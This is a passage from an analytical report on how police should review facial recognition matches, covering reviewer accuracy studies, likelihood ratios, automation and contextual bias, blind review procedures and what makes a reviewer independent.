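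### Training reviewers or selecting them

A police force that wants better reviewers can train the ones it has or choose people with more ability. The evidence for training is disappointing. Carragher and Hancock summarize earlier research as showing that courses lasting hours or days improve accuracy by about 6% at best, and sometimes not at all. In some experiments, beginners improved when they were told which features to look at or given feedback on their answers, though the gains from feedback were modest. OSAC's *Evaluation into the validity of facial comparison training methods* (2023) still listed the validity of training methods as a subject that needed research.

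Practice alone does not help either. Carragher and Hancock had 113 people complete the same test of 80 pairs three times, and their accuracy did not improve. But people do change their answers on particular pairs. In an earlier study they describe, participants scored about 90% on each of three days, but answered only 75% to 80% of the pairs correctly on all three. Averaging one person's three answers improved accuracy, because people do not always repeat their mistakes. A reviewer could therefore benefit from looking at a difficult pair again on another day, although combining different people's answers helped more.

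Selection looks more promising than training, because the differences between people are large and fairly stable. Scores on the Australian candidate lists ranged from 20% to 85%, even though the passport office's staff had similar jobs. A force could gain more by testing its staff and giving the work to the best of them than by sending everyone on a course.

But a test for reviewers has to resemble their work. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (Ramon and Vowels, 2026) analysed results from 270 Berlin police officers who took three laboratory tests and five tests built from real police images. The wrong answers in the police tests included people whom an algorithm had mistaken for the target. The 68 officers who qualified as super-recognisers on the laboratory tests did better as a group on all five police tests. But the laboratory tests missed some officers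 who excelled with police images, and officers who were strong at one task were not always strong at another. The officers were volunteers from a force of nearly 18,000, and Ramon helped develop the police tests, so an independent trial would be useful.

In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) give another reason to select reviewers for accuracy. They averaged an algorithm's scores with the ratings of each of 73 people, who ranged from students to examiners. They measured accuracy as an AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of images of the same person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair of images of different people. Guessing gives 0.5, and the algorithm alone reached 0.947. Adding the ratings of people who scored up to 0.092 below the algorithm still improved accuracy, presumably because they made different mistakes. Adding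 the ratings of most people who scored lower than that reduced it.

Average accuracy rose to 0.969 when the researchers combined the algorithm only with people inside that range and otherwise used the algorithm alone. This finding undermines the idea that any human check is better than none. But 0.092 is not a pass mark for police staff, because a police reviewer accepts or rejects a match rather than adding a score to an average.

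### 801 reviewers and four commercial algorithms

None of these studies shows how a reviewer's accuracy changes as the software gets stricter. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*. They ran four commercial algorithms on 2,290 good photographs of 2,087 people, which gave almost nine million comparisons, to find pairs of strangers whom each algorithm would wrongly match.

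The researchers sorted these pairs into three bands by false match rate, which falls as the threshold rises. The lowest-security band held pairs that an algorithm would match at a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000 but not at one in 10,000. The middle band ran from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the highest from one in 100,000 to one in a million. The researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band, excluding twins.

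The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison. Each saw 12 pairs of faces chosen with one algorithm. Nine pairs showed two different people, with three pairs from each band, and the other three showed the same person. The reviewers had no time limit and answered on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different". Nobody told the reviewers what the algorithm had decided.

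Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the lowest setting and 21% at the highest. The published measures of sensitivity and bias imply about 10% at the middle setting, so most of the increase came between the middle setting and the strictest. Reviewers also recognised only 67% of the true matches and rejected the rest.

The share of false matches that reviewers detected therefore fell from about 91% to 79%, and the share they wrongly accepted more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues write in their discussion that detection "dropped by more than half", which does not fit their data.

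The choice of algorithm also mattered. At the highest setting, the published measures imply that reviewers accepted about 16% or 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth. The four algorithms had similar error rates of their own, so a police force that compared only those rates would have missed the difference. However, each figure is based on only three pairs of strangers. Hundreds of people judged each pair, so the results for those faces are fairly precise, but one unusually close pair of lookalikes could change the ranking. The results give buyers a reason to test reviewers with each product, but they do not show which product is best.

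Several features of the experiment limit what the police can learn from it. All the photographs were sharp, well lit and taken from the front, so real reviewers with CCTV stills may do worse. The team chose the hardest pairs of strangers in each band, so reviewers would probably do better with typical false matches at the same setting. The true pairs were also difficult, because they had the lowest scores of any above the strictest threshold. Three quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different". Each reviewer judged one pair at a time instead of a candidate list.

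The difference between judging a pair and choosing from a list may explain why the Australian passport officers seem so much worse. If a reviewer has an independent 8.5% chance of accepting each stranger, the chance of accepting at least one of eight is about 51%. If the chance for each stranger is 21%, it rises to about 85%. People compare the candidates on a real list with each other, so their choices are not independent, but a reviewer can still be right about most individual faces and pick a stranger from half the lists.

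### How much one verdict is worth

These results make it possible to calculate how strongly one reviewer's "same person" supports a match. Dividing the reviewers' acceptance rate for true matches by their rate for false ones gives the likelihood ratio:

Lowest setting: 0.67 ÷ 0.085 = 7.9

Highest setting: 0.67 ÷ 0.21 = 3.2

At the highest setting, an untrained reviewer is therefore about three times as likely to say "same person" when it is true as when it is false. The table shows what each ratio does to the chance of a true match:

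| Software setting | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a true match after "same", if it was 50% before | If it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 7.9 | 89% | 47% |
| Middle | about 6.4 | 87% | 42% |
| Highest | 3.2 | 76% | 26% |

If a match was as likely to be right as wrong before review, a ratio of 3.2 makes the odds 3.2 to one that an accepted match is right, a probability of 76%. Almost one in four accepted matches would then identify the wrong person. If only one match in ten was right before review, nearly three quarters of the accepted matches would still be wrong.

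The likelihood ratio also depends on the algorithm. At the highest setting, it is about 4 for the two algorithms whose errors were easiest to spot and about 2.4 for the worst. A ratio of 2.4 raises a 50% chance to only 70%.

A verdict of "different people" is also weaker evidence than it seems. Reviewers answered "different people" or "not sure" for 33% of the true pairs and 79% of the false ones at the highest setting. If the chance of a true match was 50% beforehand, it is still about 29% after one of these answers. An investigator with other strong evidence implicating a candidate therefore has no reason to abandon the case because an untrained reviewer rejected the match, unless the reviewer can point to a feature that excludes the candidate.

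These figures are averages for members of the public, so a police force should not treat them as fixed values for its reviewers. A good examiner's judgment of "same person" should be much stronger evidence than the averages suggest, while a tired officer's judgment of a dark still may be almost no evidence at all. A force can find out how reliable its reviewers are only by testing them on matches from its own system. *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* reports that forensic facial examiners are already moving from verdicts such as "it is a match" to likelihood ratios. To do the same for ordinary reviews, a police force would at least need to know how often its reviewers are wrong.

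### Why better software leaves harder mistakes

Reviewers do worse when the software is stricter because the mistakes that remain are harder to spot. At a loose threshold, the software reports some strangers who only vaguely resemble the offender, and almost anyone can reject them. A stricter threshold removes these strangers and leaves the closest lookalikes. A better algorithm has a similar effect because it can work at a much stricter threshold without missing too many of the right people.

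Police searches may already use a stricter setting than any in the experiment. At a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm behind the British database returned a stranger in 2.7% of searches of a gallery of about 180,000 images. If errors are independent, that is roughly one false match in 6.6 million comparisons. Edakoth and colleagues did not have enough photographs to test pairs that rare, but they expect reviewers to do even worse with them.

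Stricter settings still protect innocent people better, because reviewers accept far fewer false matches in total, even though they accept a larger share of them. Suppose that software makes a million comparisons between strangers. With a false match rate of one in 1,000, it reports 1,000 false matches, and at the error rates in the experiment a reviewer accepts about 88 of them. With a rate of one in 100,000, it reports ten, and the reviewer accepts two or three. These numbers are rough, because the researchers measured the error rates on the hardest pairs in each band, but the gap is much too large for that to reverse the conclusion.

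This doesn't justify dropping the review either, because even at the highest setting, people with no training rejected 79% of the false matches. They could do this because people judge faces differently from an algorithm and may notice a scar or a mole that the software ignores. They also rejected a third of the true matches, though trained reviewers might reject fewer.

The volunteers had an advantage over police reviewers because they did not know the software had already matched the faces. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), people who were shown a system's answers often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs that most people find easy.

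## Keeping the score and the case file from deciding the comparison

A police reviewer normally knows that software has picked the face on the screen. The screen may also show the similarity score, the candidate's place on the list and the candidate's criminal record. Each of these can make two faces look more alike than they are.

Two different biases affect the comparison. Automation bias is deference to the verdict, score or rank that the software reports for the images. Contextual bias comes from information about the person or the case, such as an old conviction, which should not influence a judgement about two photographs.

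Suppose a search returns a stranger whose eyes and jaw closely resemble a burglar's but whose nose is different. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.9 may decide that the lens distorted the nose. The reviewer's opinion then adds no independent check, because it repeats the software's mistake. Contextual bias leads the reviewer to repeat the investigator's mistakes instead. If the investigator suspected the man because of his two burglary convictions, and the reviewer sees a stronger likeness after learning of them, the match is not independent evidence for that suspicion. Hiding the score doesn't prevent a criminal record from swaying the reviewer, so police have to control access to both.

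### People who saw the verdict first

Researchers have measured these effects on faces mostly with students and members of the public. None of the face experiments described here tested police officers.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers in Maryland twelve pairs of faces on paper and analysed the answers of 343. Some saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", attributed to a computer in one group and to a human in another. Half of the labels were wrong.

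| Label shown | False matches accepted | True matches accepted | Likelihood ratio of a "same" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 3.7 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 3.9 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 2.9 |

The labels changed how much likeness people wanted before answering "same", but did not measurably reduce their ability to tell faces apart. For answers near the middle of the seven-point scale, the shift was as large as a full step, enough to turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain" that the pair showed one person. So a reviewer can study both faces closely and still be biased, and advice to pay more attention would not address the problem.

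Reviewers see only the faces that the software picked, so a search never labels a candidate "different". In police work, the bias therefore runs almost entirely towards acceptance. Edakoth and colleagues' untrained reviewers, who saw no labels, accepted 21% of the false matches at the strictest setting. If a "same" label had influenced them as much as it influenced the Maryland volunteers, they would have accepted about 27%, and the likelihood ratio of their "same" answers would have fallen from 3.2 to about 2.5. This extrapolation is rough, partly because the gap between the "same" label and no label could be smaller than the table suggests.

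Telling people to disregard the label doesn't stop it from affecting their judgments. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, ran three experiments with 30 University of Kent students in each. The students judged 210 pairs of faces, only 15 of which showed two different people, and one label in five was wrong. In the first experiment, students were told to ignore the labels, but they were right about 61% of the different-person pairs when the label wrongly said "same" and 69% when it said "different". In the second, they were told that some labels were wrong and that they should check each pair carefully, and the corresponding figures were 48% and 70%.

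In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann removed wrong labels from the first two thirds of the test and, at the start, told students whether each answer was right. When wrong labels then appeared, accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one. Each student saw only one such pair at that stage, so the figure is imprecise. But an officer who uses good software on easy cases gets much the same training, seeing a long run of correct matches before a false one.

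Poor images probably increase the score's influence on reviewers. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on an algorithm when masks covered part of the faces. A dark CCTV image also gives a reviewer less to go on, and so more reason to rely on the score.

### Random scores and random criminal records

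Stewart and Kukucka (2025) ran the most direct test of both biases in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They recruited 149 American adults online. In each of two simulated searches, participants compared a real surveillance image with photographs the researchers had found on the internet of three similar-looking candidates, all presumably innocent.

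In one search, the researchers randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84 to the three candidates. Participants rated the faces for likeness on a scale from 1 to 7, and the ratings averaged 4.21 for whichever face had the 98, 3.58 for the face with the 90 and 3.20 for the face with the 84. Yet the scores had no effect on whom participants finally identified. Of the 110 who picked somebody, about a third chose each candidate.

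In the other search, the researchers randomly assigned each face one biographical detail: convictions for similar crimes, being in prison when the crime took place, or past service in the Coast Guard. These details had a small and statistically borderline effect on likeness ratings. But of the 84 people who picked a culprit, 51% chose the man with the convictions, compared with 26% for the prisoner and 23% for the Coast Guard veteran.

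Stewart and Kukucka conclude that both biases impeded the searches, which is a little stronger than their results allow. The scores changed how alike the faces looked to participants but not whom they accused, while the criminal record had its clearest effect on the accusation. The results also don't show that a record is more dangerous than a score, because the score test used only white faces, the biography test used only Black faces, and most participants were white. Many participants were also inattentive. Only 21 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had read, which may explain why 22 accused a man who was in prison at the time.

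Better evidence about professionals comes from fingerprint examination. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2006 study by Itiel Dror and David Charlton in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In a 2012 study, Dror and colleagues shuffled the candidate lists from a fingerprint database before examiners saw them. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to declare it a match, whether or not it was correct. Comparing faces is a different task, but a reviewer with a ranked list of lookalikes has the same temptation to favour the top candidate.

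### What happened in London and Madrid

*Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, by Fussey and Murray, describes trials in which police officers took part. The Metropolitan Police invited the two academics to observe the last six of its ten test deployments of live facial recognition, which ended in 2019. The system produced 42 matches. Officers judged 26 credible enough to stop the person, but lost four of those people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the system had matched eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

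Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene", which Computer Weekly describes as a form of automation bias. The counts are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it. Officers rejected 16 matches, so they did not accept every alert, and nobody asked a comparison group to judge the same faces without an alert. An officer may also doubt a match and still think it worth a short conversation. The trial does show that human review, as those officers practised it, let through more wrong matches than correct ones.

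The Metropolitan Police now reports far fewer false alerts, but rare errors are harder to catch. Mueller and colleagues cite experiments by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about a quarter of the mismatched face pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when only one pair in ten was mismatched.

A colleague's opinion can bias a reviewer as much as a computer's result can. In Howard and colleagues' study, more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%), but labels from both sources swayed them equally. This is a serious problem for any system in which a second person checks the first person's work, as the FBI found in 2004.

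In March of that year, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose database returned 20 candidates. An examiner decided that the fourth, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left the print. A second examiner and a unit chief verified the identification, both knowing the first examiner's conclusion. In April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its result and arrested Mayfield in May, and a court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man.

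The US Justice Department's Inspector General reviewed the case in 2006 and found that the two men's prints were unusually similar, but also that the examiners had reasoned in circles. Once they had seen Mayfield's print, they began to find details in the blurred Madrid print that were not there. They did not know at first that Mayfield was a Muslim convert who had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute, but the Inspector General thought that learning this later probably made them less willing to reconsider.

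Three more experts therefore examined the print, and all made the same mistake. Blind verification might not have protected Mayfield, since prints that similar could have fooled an examiner who knew nothing about the case. But the experts already knew the earlier conclusion, so their agreement made the evidence look much stronger than it was. Britain's second check has the same weakness if the investigator looks at the images after learning that a reviewer has accepted the match.

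### An order for the review

Stewart and Kukucka recommend a method called Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded, which Dror and Kukucka published in 2021. Under this method, people who make a judgement never see irrelevant information. If information is relevant but could bias them, they see as little of it as possible, as late as possible, and keep a record of what they saw and when. For a retrospective search, the method could work like this:

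1. The reviewer assesses the probe image alone and writes down which features are clear enough to use.
2. An operator, or the software, removes the scores, ranks, names and case details and shuffles the candidates.
3. The operator adds unmarked photographs of lookalikes who cannot be the offender.
4. The reviewer compares the faces one at a time and records a verdict, reasons and a level of confidence for each.
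5. A second reviewer does the same with the same set of faces.
6. The operator reveals the remaining information in a fixed order, and the reviewers log any change of mind beside the original verdict.

Writing down the features first guards against the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case. A reviewer who has noted that the nose is too blurred to use cannot later count its shape as a point of agreement without contradicting the record. The support for this step comes from fingerprint examination, not from an experiment with faces.

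The evidence is strongest for removing the score and rank. It includes Dror and colleagues' work with shuffled lists and Fysh and Bindemann's finding that students failed to ignore a label they could see. The operator should also crop the photographs in the same way. Fysh and Bindemann cite research in which people accepted more false matches when one of the photographs was in a passport frame, and the layout of a custody record might have a similar effect. The operator should keep the date of each photograph, because the reviewer needs it to allow for ageing.

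The known non-matches are included because everyone on an ordinary candidate list is a potential suspect. In a properly run identity parade, most of the faces belong to volunteers, so a witness who guesses will usually pick someone the police know to be innocent. Stewart and Kukucka quote a description of the candidate list as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". On an ordinary list of five candidates, a reviewer who always picks somebody but can't tell the faces apart will implicate a potential suspect every time. If the list instead contains one candidate and four equally good lookalikes who are known non-matches, the same reviewer will pick a known non-match four times out of five, which exposes the mistake and harms nobody.

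Including known non-matches also makes wrong faces common enough for reviewers to expect them. Good non-matches are hard to find. Stewart and Kukucka suggest using photographs of people who died before the crime. These people would have to resemble the offender as closely as the real candidates do, so the operator should find them with the same software, and their photographs must not look noticeably older. This step is still a proposal, and Stewart and Kukucka did not test it.

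Looking at one face at a time and being reminded that the offender may not be on the list each discourage reviewers from choosing a face just because it is the closest match there. Both ideas come from research on eyewitnesses. Howard and colleagues cite a mock identity parade in which people required a stronger likeness when they saw the faces one after another. Reviewers who use these methods will probably also miss some true matches, but that is acceptable if a match may lead to an arrest.

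The second reviewer needs the whole shuffled set. If a force passes on only the candidates the first reviewer accepted, the second reviewer can work out the first one's verdict.

Once both verdicts are on record, the reviewers can see the software's score and rank, then each other's verdicts, and finally any case information that bears on the face itself, such as a nose broken after the custody photograph. This order makes it possible to tell which piece of information changed a reviewer's mind. Only the investigator receives the criminal record, the address and any alibi.

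Deciding before seeing the system's verdict gives only partial protection. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 American adults judged 78 pairs of faces. After each judgment, they saw the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92% of the time, and they could then change their answer. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, participants changed a correct answer to the system's wrong one in 138 of 774 cases (18%). They switched from 33% of the answers they had called guesses and 7% of those they had called definite. The faces were no longer on the screen when participants reconsidered, so a reviewer who can look again might be better at resisting the system's errors.

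For this reason, the reviewer's original verdict and confidence have to stay in the record. Suppose a reviewer rejects a candidate, sees a score of 0.95 and then accepts the candidate. The reviewer may be right to change, but the score caused the acceptance, so the investigator should not count the two as separate pieces of evidence.

### Whether hiding the score wastes information

A similarity score is evidence, and people who see an accurate system's answers make better decisions on average. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from 65% to 79%. Carragher and Hancock found the same in five experiments with 608 British adults. In the first, a system that was right 97.6% of the time raised its users' accuracy from 75% to 83%, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology (Cohen's d of 0.90).

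But these people would have been even more accurate if they had copied the system's answers, because they overruled many correct ones. The gains also depended on the system being nearly always right and on half the pairs being true matches. When most people on a candidate list are not the person sought, a reviewer who goes along with the software will accept many more errors.

The score is still used even if the reviewer never sees it. The search has already used it to choose the candidates, and the investigator can still weigh it together with the reviewer's verdict. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the score and the verdict requires that the verdict not depend on the score.

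If a force insists on displaying the algorithm's result, a similarity score seems safer than the word "match". Mueller and colleagues gave 54 Londoners an algorithm's similarity score and another 56 only its verdict. Both groups were equally accurate, but seeing only the verdict made people more likely to answer "match" and overconfident about difficult pairs. The algorithm made no mistakes on the test, so the study doesn't show whether a score would help people catch its errors. Carragher and Hancock found no clear benefit from adding a score to the verdict.

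One can defend case information in the same way, since a man with burglary convictions may be more likely to have committed a burglary. Suppose the convictions make him three times as likely. The investigator should count that factor once. If the convictions also helped persuade the reviewer, the investigator may count the factor of three again as part of the facial match and, in the worst case, treat the man as nine times as likely.

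### The time it takes

Blinding need not take much time. Software can hide scores and shuffle a list automatically, and comparisons can be quick. Most of Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers judged 12 pairs within ten minutes. If the extra steps added five minutes, which is a guess, to each of the 25,000 searches that British forces run every month, the total would be about 2,100 hours a month, or the work of some 14 full-time staff across the country. Adding a second reviewer and finding suitable lookalikes could easily make the total several times higher, although many searches return no candidate and would need none of these steps.

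In an emergency, a force could leave out the lookalikes and do the second review later. It should still hide the score, which takes no time. People rely on the software more when they are rushed. In Hua and colleagues' study, participants changed their answers on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second look and on 14.8% after ten seconds.

Blinding the reviewer is harder in live facial recognition because an officer who receives an alert already knows that the software has found a match. The officer may also need to know before approaching someone that the person is wanted for a violent crime. A colleague in the van could compare the two faces before seeing the score or the reason for the alert, then give the officer the result along with any warning. For a retrospective search there is usually time to follow the full order, but the reviewer cannot be the investigator, who has already read the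 case file.

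## Choosing a reviewer who is independent of the investigation

If the investigator is ruled out, the reviewer could be a colleague in the same office, a specialist unit, another police force or a panel of professors. Any of them might count as independent, but an outside reviewer can still make the same mistake an insider would.

Denver police arrested Steve Talley, a financial adviser, in September 2014 for two bank robberies. They released him about two months later, after his employer's recordings showed that he had been at his desk during the first robbery. A detective then asked the FBI to compare stills from both robberies with photographs of Talley. According to The Intercept's *How a Facial Recognition Mismatch Can Ruin Your Life*, an FBI examiner decided that Talley was not the first robber but that the second "appears to be Talley". Police arrested him again in December 2015. The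 examiner was wrong, and software did not cause the error, because the examiner had compared the faces by eye.

The examiner worked for a different organisation and had cleared Talley of one robbery, so there is little reason to think the examiner wanted to please the Denver police. But the detective had asked about only one man, so the examiner knew whom the police suspected. The stills were also blurred and taken from a high angle, and the second robber wore a cap and sunglasses. Another examiner could easily have made the same mistake.

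### Four meanings of "independent"

A reviewer can be independent by having no role in the case, by having no stake in the result, so that their workload, reputation and career do not depend on it, or by not knowing what an earlier reviewer decided. Two reviewers are statistically independent if their errors coincide only by chance, so that a lookalike who fools one is no more likely than any other lookalike to fool the second.

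A reviewer can be independent in one sense but not in others. A detective from another squad has no role in a burglary case, but has a stake in it if both squads share a target for solved crimes. A member of the investigating team who compares the faces without knowing the first verdict still has both a role and a stake. The court-appointed expert in the Madrid fingerprint case did not work for the FBI, but knew the FBI's conclusion and agreed with it.

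Two reviewers who know nothing about the case or each other can still make the same mistake because they are looking at the same facial features. A police force can use rotas and software to keep reviewers from seeing the case file or each other's verdicts, but it can't ensure that they won't make the same errors. It can measure how often they do by giving both reviewers the same known false matches and counting how many they both accept.

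### How much a second reviewer adds

At the strictest setting that Edakoth and colleagues tested, untrained reviewers accepted 67% of true matches and 21% of false ones, so one reviewer's judgment of "same person" had a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. The researchers did not report how often two reviewers made the same mistake, so the calculations below only illustrate what a second reviewer might add.

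Suppose that police act only if two reviewers accept a match, and that the reviewers' errors coincide only by chance:

Both accept a true match: 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.45

Both accept a false match: 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.044

Likelihood ratio: 0.449 ÷ 0.0441 = about 10

The second reviewer rejects almost four fifths of the false matches that the first one accepted, but the police keep only 45% of the true matches the software found.

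If the second reviewer always copies the first, 67% of true matches and 21% of false ones still pass review, so the ratio of the two rates is still 3.2. The second signature adds no evidence, though it may make the match look stronger.

Most real pairs of reviewers probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that the second reviewer copies the first half the time and otherwise makes an independent judgement:

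Both accept a true match: 0.67 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67) = 0.56

Both accept a false match: 0.21 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21) = 0.127

Likelihood ratio: 0.559 ÷ 0.127 = 4.4

Copying half the time therefore removes most of the benefit. Hiding the first verdict prevents copying, but it doesn't make difficult faces easier. Suppose that one lookalike in five fools 65% of reviewers, while the others fool 10%. Each reviewer would still accept 21% of false matches on average, but two blind reviewers would both accept about 9%, instead of the 4.4% expected if their errors were independent. If their errors on true matches still coincided only by chance, the likelihood ratio would be about 4.9, hardly better than with a colleague who copies half the time.

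| Second reviewer | True matches both accept | False matches both accept | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a true match, if 50% before | If 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 76% | 26% |
| Copies half the time | 56% | 13% | 4.4 | 81% | 33% |
| Blind, but some lookalikes fool most people | 45% | 9% | 4.9 | 83% | 35% |
| Blind, and errors coincide only by chance | 45% | 4% | 10.2 | 91% | 53% |

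The volunteers accepted many more false matches from some algorithms than from others, so some lookalikes are probably harder for everyone. A force could pair people who work differently, such as an examiner who compares features one by one and a super-recogniser who relies more on natural ability, and test whether they make the same errors less often.

The force also needs a rule for disagreements between reviewers. If one untrained reviewer accepts a match and the other rejects it, the two verdicts together have a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, so the investigator knows little more than before the review. If the force acts when either reviewer accepts, it accepts 89% of true matches but also 38% of false ones. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance then falls to 2.4, lower than with one reviewer. The same problem arises when an investigator keeps asking colleagues until one accepts the match,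 so the force should set the rule before anyone sees the faces.

### Outsiders and people who know the case

Most of the evidence for using an outside reviewer comes from research on bias. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, randomly assigned criminal records affected whom people accused, and an investigator knows much more about a suspect than one random detail. But the participants were members of the public. A direct test would give the same candidate lists to detectives on the case and to equally skilled outsiders, and compare their errors.

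Police already accept a similar principle for eyewitnesses. Jeffery Hart, the detective in Talley's case, personally showed a bank teller six photographs, and she picked Talley with 85% certainty. Denver's internal affairs bureau called this "improper" because an investigator who did not know which man was the suspect should have shown her the photographs, and the force disciplined Hart. But the comparison he requested from the FBI involved photographs of only one suspect, like an identity parade with one person in it.

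The best argument for choosing a reviewer involved in the investigation is that some officers know the suspect's face. *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* notes that people can recognise familiar faces even in degraded images, so an officer who knows the suspect may do better with a dark still than a trained examiner who has never met them. An investigator who knows the suspect only from the case file lacks this advantage but still has the biases of someone involved in the investigation.

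Even people who know a face well can misidentify it. Three of Talley's acquaintances called the police after seeing pictures of the second robber, and his estranged ex-wife identified him in photographs from both robberies.

Before requesting a search, Dutch police investigators can ask officers or witnesses who know the possible suspects whether they recognise the person in the picture. The World Economic Forum's *A Policy Framework for Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (2022), written with INTERPOL, the UN's crime research institute and the Dutch police, describes this procedure. Asking before the search is sensible because an officer's recognition is worth much less if the officer first hears the name from the search. If the officer names someone beforehand and the software then returns the same person, the two results support each other.

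Investigators also know facts about a suspect that a face does not show, such as height. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after using facial recognition in a public lewdness case. "The guy they were looking for was [5-foot-6], and I'm 6-2," Williams said, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. An investigator could notice this difference, but a reviewer who sees only two faces could not. The investigator should therefore be able to reject a match after the review, but does not need to conduct the review to do so.

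Another argument for using insiders is speed. Kathryn Stone of HMICFRS praised retrospective searches because officers "can get results in seconds", and waiting for a specialist could take much longer. But a second review is possible in some urgent cases. Border guards who suspect that a traveller is a wanted person can send a photograph to INTERPOL for an urgent search. According to the World Economic Forum's framework, two INTERPOL examiners must agree before the guards are told of a possible match. The framework doesn't specify how long this takes.

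The framework allows police to act without expert verification in exceptional live searches, such as those to prevent an imminent terrorist attack or find a fugitive terrorist. According to the framework, neither INTERPOL nor the Dutch police have used the technology this way. Most retrospective searches are far less urgent. Hart obtained his FBI comparison after Talley's first arrest, so taking a few more hours for a blind second examiner would not have affected public safety.

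There is also a case for making one person accountable. If three people approve a match, each may assume that the others checked it properly, and nobody may accept the blame for a mistake. The Italian draft decree avoids this by making one officer responsible for each search. But a police force can make the reviewer responsible for the comparison and the investigator responsible for the arrest, which is clearer than making one person responsible for both. There is little data to support either side of this argument.

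The shortage of experts is a more serious problem. The FBI's unit had about five people comparing faces in 2012, each with two years' training, although The Intercept reports that it has grown since. Biometric Update reports that two British forces each made over 25,000 search requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than a thousand. A force with fewer than three requests a day could not easily justify two specialists of its own, but it could share a unit with neighbouring forces. Reviewers in a shared unit would also usually have no role in the case.

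If a force has to choose, one expert may be better than two amateurs. On one test of difficult face pairs in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, forensic examiners scored 90% and students 82%. Suppose each group was as accurate on true pairs as on false ones, which these averages do not show. One examiner would then accept 90% of true matches, and each acceptance would have a likelihood ratio of 9. If two students both had to accept a match and their errors were independent, the ratio would be about 21, but they would accept only 67% of true matches. If the second student copied the first student's answer half the time, the ratio would fall to about 7.

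### The EU court's test of independence

The EU's Court of Justice developed a strict test of independence in cases about phone data. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), Estonian prosecutors had authorised access to the phone records of a woman later convicted of theft and other offences. The court held that prosecutors who direct an investigation cannot authorise such access, even if the law also requires them to look for evidence in the suspect's favour.

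*G.D.* (2022) concerned an Irishman convicted of murder partly on the basis of phone data. Irish law let a police officer approve requests for such data, assisted by a police unit with some autonomy, and a court could review the decision later. The Court of Justice held that this arrangement was not independent enough.

Gialuz summarises the test as two conditions. The authority that controls access must not be involved in the investigation, and it must be neutral between the parties to the criminal proceedings, which roughly means having no stake in the result.

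Neither case involved comparing faces. The court was ruling on who may authorise access to phone records, a decision that requires weighing someone's privacy against the needs of an investigation. A facial reviewer has to answer a factual question, whether two pictures show the same person. The test also comes from EU law on privacy and data protection, so a lawyer could not simply cite *Prokuratuur* as proof that an investigator may not check a match.

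The reason for the test still applies. The court did not trust people who are pursuing a suspect to judge their own request objectively, even when they have a duty to be fair. An investigator who compares the faces has the same conflict of interest, which can easily affect the result when the picture is blurred. A wrong match can also deprive someone of their liberty, which is at least as serious as a search of their phone records. A government could therefore reasonably adopt the first condition as a rule for facial review, although the judgments do not require it to.

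The full test would be too strict in some ways and too weak in others for this purpose. Applied as strictly as in *G.D.*, it would probably exclude any specialist police unit, including the Dutch examiners, and much of the available expertise would be lost. Yet a judge with no skill at comparing faces would pass. So would a forensic institute whose second expert always knows what the first one decided, because neither condition covers what the second expert knows or whether the two experts make the same errors.

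Gialuz also applies the test only to who authorises a search, not to facial review. He regards a search of faces recorded at an event as a form of identification that prosecutors, not the police, should carry out under Italian procedure. But the court considered prosecutors too involved to authorise access to phone data.

One of Gialuz's objections to prosecutors does apply to police reviewers. The June draft let prosecutors authorise preventive live searches at the request of police chiefs, and he points out that prosecutors depend on those chiefs for investigative staff. A facial examiner whose budget or promotion depends on the head of investigations would have a similar reason not to disappoint that person. Moving the examiners to another department does not help if they still report to the head of investigations.

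### Who reviews a match in practice

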